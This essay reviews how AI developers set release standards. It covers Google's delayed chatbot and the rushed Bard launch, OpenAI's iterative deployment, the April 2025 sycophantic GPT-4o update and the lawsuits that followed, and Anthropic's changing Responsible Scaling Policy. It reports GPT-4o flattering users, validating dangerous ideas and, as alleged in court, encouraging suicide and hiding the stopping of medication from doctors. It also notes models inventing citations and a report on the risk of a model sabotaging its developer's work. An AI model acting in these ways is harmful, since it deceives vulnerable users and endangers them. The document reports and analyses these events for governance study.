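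Google had reason to worry about what a chatbot might say. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. According to PPC Land, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the internal version of LaMDA was "a lot more toxic" than the restricted version Google let people try in 2022.

But Google's executives also feared for its search advertising business and its reputation, Fox Business reports. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022. When staff asked in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that the company had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean added that a small startup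 could be less careful, Entrepreneur reports.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

Two other developers released systems with similar faults that November. On 15 November, Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on millions of scientific papers and other texts. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon found that it wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense and invented papers, attributing some to real scientists. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, but researchers could still get the weights and run the model themselves.

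OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview". Like Galactica, it made things up, as OpenAI warned at launch, but it became enormously popular. This was partly because OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and turn down some harmful requests. Presentation probably mattered as well. Meta had offered Galactica as a scientific tool, for which false citations are close to disqualifying. People who tried ChatGPT for poems and jokes could overlook its mistakes, so whether a given error rate is acceptable may depend on how the system is used.

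### Google hurries Bard out

ChatGPT's success changed Google's standard within weeks. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness for release. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that a product might not need 99% on fairness and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough. Leaders also decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

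Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9% on 8 February, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*).

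The telescope mistake is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The Irish Times' *Alphabet shares lose €93bn in value* (2023) also attributes the fall to a disappointing company event the same day, and Microsoft's demonstration of Bing contained errors too, according to Fortune (2023). Investors probably reacted to the threat to Google's search business and took the error as a sign that the company was not ready. The $100 billion was a drop in the company's market value, not money that Google paid out.

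Before Bard's public release, one employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar", and another said its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her own team had concluded that Bard was not ready, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

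### Did caution cost Google its lead?

Google had a capable chatbot at least two years before ChatGPT. By not releasing it, Google lost two of the chatbot's main developers and the chance to learn from users. In that sense, Google did lose the lead in chatbots through caution, but safety was only part of the reason for that caution.

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, puts more weight on neglect. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) said the company had "messed up" by investing too little and not taking the technology seriously enough. He also said it had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. According to NDTV, Pichai recalls that Google had a higher standard of quality and was perhaps only months from a launch. Both men were speaking years later, and Pichai's account is more favorable to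 the company.

The speed of the change in December 2022 suggests that commercial reasons mattered a lot. ChatGPT's arrival raised the commercial cost of waiting, and it may have reduced the damage an error would do to Google's reputation, because people now expected chatbots to make mistakes. It did not make Google's own chatbot any more accurate or fair. There is also a reasonable safety argument for the change, since holding back a chatbot prevents less harm once a rival's is available, but the employees' accounts are mainly about catching up.

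The loss was not permanent. By November 2025 an analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) was calling Google a "sleeping giant that is now fully awake", and Fortune (2026) put Alphabet's value at $3.9 trillion. Google had its own computing infrastructure, plenty of data and steady profits, so it could recover from a late start, though a smaller developer might not have.

### The argument for iterative deployment

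OpenAI calls its practice of releasing systems early "iterative deployment". Sam Altman, its chief executive, set out the general case for it in February 2023. He argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people, institutions and lawmakers time to understand them and adapt, which they would not have if a very powerful system appeared all at once. He also argued that developers learn from use what their tests miss, so each release should make the next one safer.

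OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the second claim, because the misuse it found was not what it had mainly prepared for. The first claim is less well supported. OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for more than two years before it released ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT still surprised most people, apparently including Google's leaders. Small steps in capability can have sudden effects once a system becomes free and easy to use.

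Iterative deployment still involves testing before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on its safety before releasing it in March 2023. Testers had much less time with some later models. More than 50 outside experts probed GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. By OpenAI's own measurements, the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

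Part of the public was already using GPT-4 by then, because Microsoft had built it into the new Bing. Some users reported disturbing conversations in February, and Microsoft limited the length of chats in response. The episode supports OpenAI's point that users find faults which testers miss. It also means that some of the public had access to the model during the six months of safety work.

The main objection to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is that rivals also learn from each release and have a reason to hurry. Google's code red is the clearest example. ChatGPT may have brought Bard forward by only a few months, if Pichai is right about how close Google was, but Google also responded by accepting a lower score on fairness and putting speed ahead of its reviewers' objections. When rivals hurry, society has less of the time to adapt that iterative deployment was supposed to provide.

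Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. OpenAI disclosed this prediction in the model's system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later.

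## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: passed by its tests, then withdrawn

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with users. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later because it had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them even when it should have objected.

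In one widely shared screenshot, the model praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes a more serious example, an encouraging reply to someone who showed signs of an eating disorder. OpenAI said the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" in ways the company had not intended.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

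OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Both are the company's own accounts, but in the second OpenAI is frank about who made which decisions.

### The change in training

To make an update like this, OpenAI first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the training system scores the model's own replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

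The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. Other changes included better use of the model's memory of a user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

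An invented example shows how training can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 50%, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations, says more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user may enjoy compliments at first but be worse off after a month of them.

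### What the tests showed

OpenAI put each update through four kinds of check before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's principles | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
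| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on people trying to misuse the model. A sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

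None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

A higher pass mark on the existing tests would therefore probably have made no difference. The A/B test was especially weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem, and a model trained to win users' approval is likely to get good ratings from them.

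### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

Some expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, and others only felt that something was off, but they didn't say that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements looked good. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later said that this was "the wrong call".

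In effect, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the testers who had doubts. Under a strict standard, it would have waited until someone had worked out what was bothering them. Users would have lost very little by waiting, since they already had a working version of GPT-4o and OpenAI expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The delay would therefore have been worthwhile even if the testers had only a modest chance of being right.

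This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they have some complaint about nearly every update, a rule that any doubt blocks a release would block nearly all of them. But OpenAI could have spent a few days testing how the model responded to bad ideas, rather than either ignoring a vague warning or letting it stop the launch indefinitely.

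### Changes to the release process

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
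- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It also planned to change the training itself, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The first change on the list raises the release standard most, because it allows testers' misgivings to outweigh a good score, though the company still decides how serious the misgivings must be. Some of the changes appeared in later releases. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy test results in the system card. Outsiders can't easily check whether managers now listen more to their testers, since companies seldom announce updates they decided not to ship.

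### Reports of shortened testing

OpenAI had already faced complaints about how quickly it tested GPT-4o before the model's original release in May 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch.

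OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful. She said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that it was "not the best way to do it". His team had done practice runs and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested.

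That was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. It would have helped only if a week was long enough for the danger to show up. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing has since suggested that it could have caused the kind of catastrophe they were testing for.

The *Financial Times* published a similar report on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside testers had recently been getting only days to evaluate new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days for o3, a new reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over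 safety processes again* notes that one person testing o3 called the haste "reckless".

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, since OpenAI spent those six months making the model safer as well as testing it. But a few days may still be too short to test a model. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months.

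Critics also objected to what OpenAI tested. It had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by fine-tuning it, for example on biological data, but the *Financial Times* reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. Testers sometimes examined a checkpoint, an unfinished version of a model, instead of the released version. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

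METR, an outside organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, said it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and with simple tools, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It said that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, and that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough on its own to manage the risk.

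None of this explains the April update. OpenAI doesn't blame a shortage of time for it, and another month of testing for biological weapons risks would not have revealed that the model flattered users. If anything, OpenAI was starting to give such problems less attention. The week before the update, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for catastrophic dangers.

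### Late and missing safety documents

Other developers also released models quickly in 2025, and some models came out without the documents the public needed to judge their testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone in late March but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April, arguing that the release was only experimental. The first card was short, and a fuller report followed in June. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later, in late August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

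A model card published six weeks after release comes too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day. Outside researchers also lose the chance to spot a gap while few people are exposed to it. A missing document doesn't prove, however, that the developer skipped the tests.

The rules on publication have become firmer, but it is much less clear that testing has become slower or more thorough. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. The report has to cover catastrophic risks, so the requirement does little about faults like sycophancy, and the law doesn't set a minimum time for testing. In October 2026, eight American states accused OpenAI of still moving from one release to the next with too little testing, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard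 and Hendrix, 2026).

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on GPT-4o. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life.

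OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued that Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, to the extent that anything could be called the cause. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it wanted to improve.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a more recent suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

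On the release standard, both families argue that OpenAI had firm protections against reproducing copyrighted material and could have built equally firm ones against the conversations that harmed their children. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide or medication at all may fail people who need help, so the two kinds of protection are not fully comparable. But the comparison still raises the question of why OpenAI set hard limits for some harms and let the model handle others case by case.

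In early 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the California cases, which share many questions of fact and law. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 of them, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The judge put the cases on hold until the court assigned a trial judge. Lawyers filed four more suits against OpenAI in October and expected them to join the same proceeding, though not all of the newer cases are about GPT-4o.

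The eight states sued separately that month, as Florida had in June. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). As of October 2026, the families and the states had not proved their allegations in court.

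### What the withdrawal fixed

The April episode partly supports OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. Within three days, users helped expose a fault that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then rolled back the update for everyone in about 24 hours, faster than most industries can replace a faulty product.

But OpenAI could probably have learned the same thing while exposing far fewer people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and the full rollout took two days. A slower rollout would have limited the damage if someone had also been reading the conversations or asking users about more than whether they liked the replies. That extra checking was necessary because the small A/B test had already put the model in front of real users without revealing the problem.

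The fault was also unusually easy to notice, because people could see the flattery in a single reply and post it online. The harms alleged in the lawsuits developed in private, sometimes over months, and someone whose delusions the model is confirming may be very unlikely to report it.

Raine died about two weeks before the update, and Wan died more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew it. If the families are right, ordinary versions of GPT-4o were dangerous too, including the kind OpenAI went back to. OpenAI had removed an especially bad update without showing that the previous version was safe.

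Removing GPT-4o altogether was harder. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were attached to the old model and protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It finally removed GPT-4o from the app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died. The longer a model stays in use, the more people may object to losing it, even if the quality they value helps make it dangerous.

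OpenAI could withdraw the update because GPT-4o ran on computers under its control. If it had published the weights, as it did with GPT-2, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept using it.

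## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a pledge to pause and its removal

OpenAI weighed good test scores against the unease of a few testers when it decided to ship its April update. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, had tried to settle such decisions in advance, at least for the most serious dangers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, listed dangerous abilities that its Claude models might develop and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

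The policy covered only catastrophes, so it did not apply to problems such as a chatbot flattering its users. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophes, and counted only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

### Safety levels and the pledge

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a capability threshold with a set of safeguards.

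| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards in the 2023 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, like a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much use (Claude 2, in 2023) | Training to refuse harmful requests; security against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; expert attempts to misuse the model; automatic detection of misuse |
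| ASL-4 and above | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

The policy separated the danger of having a model from the danger of letting people use it. A thief could misuse a model that Anthropic had never released, so the company had to have ASL-3 security in place before further training any model that required it. The other ASL-3 safeguards had to be ready before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts failed to get serious help from it with the safeguards in place, after spending at least "many dozens of hours" trying on each dangerous subject.

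Anthropic therefore committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It also said in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

The policy left Anthropic two ways to avoid a pause. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. Its board could also amend the policy at any time, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

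### A margin that nobody could measure

A promise to stop at a threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model is approaching it. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and whenever their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is a rough measure of the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

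Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so the alarm is set at 100. A model tested at 99 would not set it off. The next test, at 396, would set off the alarm while the model was still well short of 600. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would then pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, the company could write a better test and continue. Otherwise training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.

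The arithmetic of the sixfold margin worked, but Anthropic couldn't tell where the margin ended. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy updates page where it fell short in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the margin at all. Anthropic thought none of this had made its models much less safe.

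Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and allowed six months between full assessments. Anthropic now had to argue that each model was still far enough from the thresholds, rather than show that it had passed tests chosen in advance. An argument can draw on more evidence than a fixed test, but it relies more on the judgement of people who want to release the model. Anthropic still pledged not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels", in the words of the executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

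### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" because Opus 4 did clearly better on important tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The concern was weapons, especially biological ones. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

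By then, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

This rule is practical because nobody could have proved whether Opus 4 was dangerous. A quick test can show that a model knows a lot of biology, but not that a novice could make a weapon with its help. Laboratory trials with people come closer, but they take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as dangerous, added the safeguards such a model would need, and released it. If it had waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards, it would have released the model with only the ordinary ones, and waiting for proof of safety might have delayed the release by many months.

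The safeguards caused little or no delay so, in the terms of the worked example at the start, a small reduction in risk was enough to justify them. Their other drawbacks were some extra computing and some harmless questions that the filters wrongly blocked.

Those filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, are separate models that read requests and replies as they appear and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions, rather than every attempt to extract a single fact. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights filled one terabyte (an invented figure) and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which gives the company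 time to notice.

The rule permits a release only if the safeguards are ready when the model is. Anthropic had started preparing them around the time of Sonnet 3.7. If it had not, it would have had to hold the release of Opus 4 because of the same doubt.

The company also had to be sure that Opus 4 didn't need a stronger standard than ASL-3, and it drew criticism on this point. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publishing a definition. Anthropic had dropped the promise two months earlier, in version 2.1, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists this change, but the summary of version 2.1 on the company's updates page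 includes only the looser commitment that replaced the promise.

The criticism is partly right. Version 2.1 did describe abilities that Anthropic would have to rule out before relying on ASL-3, such as substantially helping a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. But Anthropic had no finished set of safeguards for the next level, so it would have had none ready to apply if it had been unable to rule those abilities out.

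Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, about a week before the release, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could manage such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters. That may well be correct, but when a company lowers a requirement days before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company did so to correct the standard or for convenience.

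### Version 3.0

The same doubt soon arose about other thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, and two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy.

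Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

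Anthropic's own commitments can fall well short of what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request, but it recommends that the industry have security good enough to frustrate even well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Under the old pledge, such a shortfall would have been a reason to pause.

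Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these promises depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic at first defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
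| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, have contained the risk | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, available at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for this situation, yet the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait if it occurs.

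The effect of uncertainty has also reversed. Uncertainty about Opus 4 was enough to require a precaution, but under version 3.0 Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about competitors, because that duty begins only with clear or strong evidence. Such evidence will often be missing, since companies keep their unreleased models secret.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it. It took a similar step that November, delaying early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

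### Risk reports and roadmaps

Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Anthropic had rejected that argument entirely in 2023.

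Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. In a later revision, in April, the company gave the trust the power to demand an outside review. But in July it stopped guaranteeing that all staff with ordinary clearance would see the unredacted reports, though at least 200 employees must still see them.

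The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who search for them for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a deadline of January 2027 and lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. A goal like this can speed up useful work, but missing it would not have stopped a release, and Anthropic itself judges whether it was met.

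### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the change that the old policy had worked in some respects. The company had developed better filters because it needed to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also gave three reasons why the policy could not continue unchanged.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which they passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. The political climate had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal interest in safety. In addition, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's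 highest security standard for model weights, which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. RAND called this standard "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would likely require help from national security agencies.

These reasons reflect a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

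The third reason is the most persuasive. Waiting for something impossible means stopping indefinitely, and Anthropic would eventually have had to do that or break its pledge. But this was foreseeable when Anthropic announced the original policy. It wrote then that ASL-4 might require methods that were still unsolved research problems, and it made the pledge anyway. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason. It explains why thresholds failed to convince outsiders, but Anthropic had already shown with Opus 4 that it could take precautions when test results were unclear.

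### Can a revisable pledge bind anyone?

A pledge to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Nothing in Anthropic's own history of the policy suggests that the pledge ever forced it to stop. The ASL-3 requirements were manageable, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels it expected to be much more burdensome. Critics can therefore fairly say that the pledge was never really a constraint.

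Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset about the retreat from "hard commitments". He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar promises. That is true, but the misunderstanding was natural because Anthropic had printed the commitment to pause in bold, and the emergency it described in 2023 was a rogue state heading for disaster, not ordinary commercial competition. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause.

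The new dependence on competitors could mean that no developer delays. Suppose three developers each promise to delay unless a rival is close behind. If all three are close together, none of them delays, even if each would have preferred that they all did. Koessler and colleagues warned of much the same problem.

Still, the pledge gave Anthropic's staff a deadline for building safeguards that the company might otherwise have put off, and other developers copied the idea. Anthropic also changed the text publicly instead of quietly deciding that its models had not reached a threshold. But it could have kept the promise to delay for any safeguard it can build alone, and made only the rest depend on others. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to safeguards it can build alone but doesn't promise to delay a release if one is late.

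### Twelve frameworks compared

Even before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy had significant gaps, though by one measure it was the best available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and explains each score.

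Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
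| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is useful because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where developers can borrow practices from older industries without solving research problems. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so even the best existing practice would leave the release standard vague.

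The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their actions, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. The researchers all did the work at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and one of them is lead author of the framework they used as a benchmark. Another team might have chosen different weights. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

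Their detailed findings are harder to dismiss than the percentages. Many companies say only that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", without making clear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Two months later, Anthropic adopted a version of this comparison with competitors.

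### The charge of unwarranted confidence

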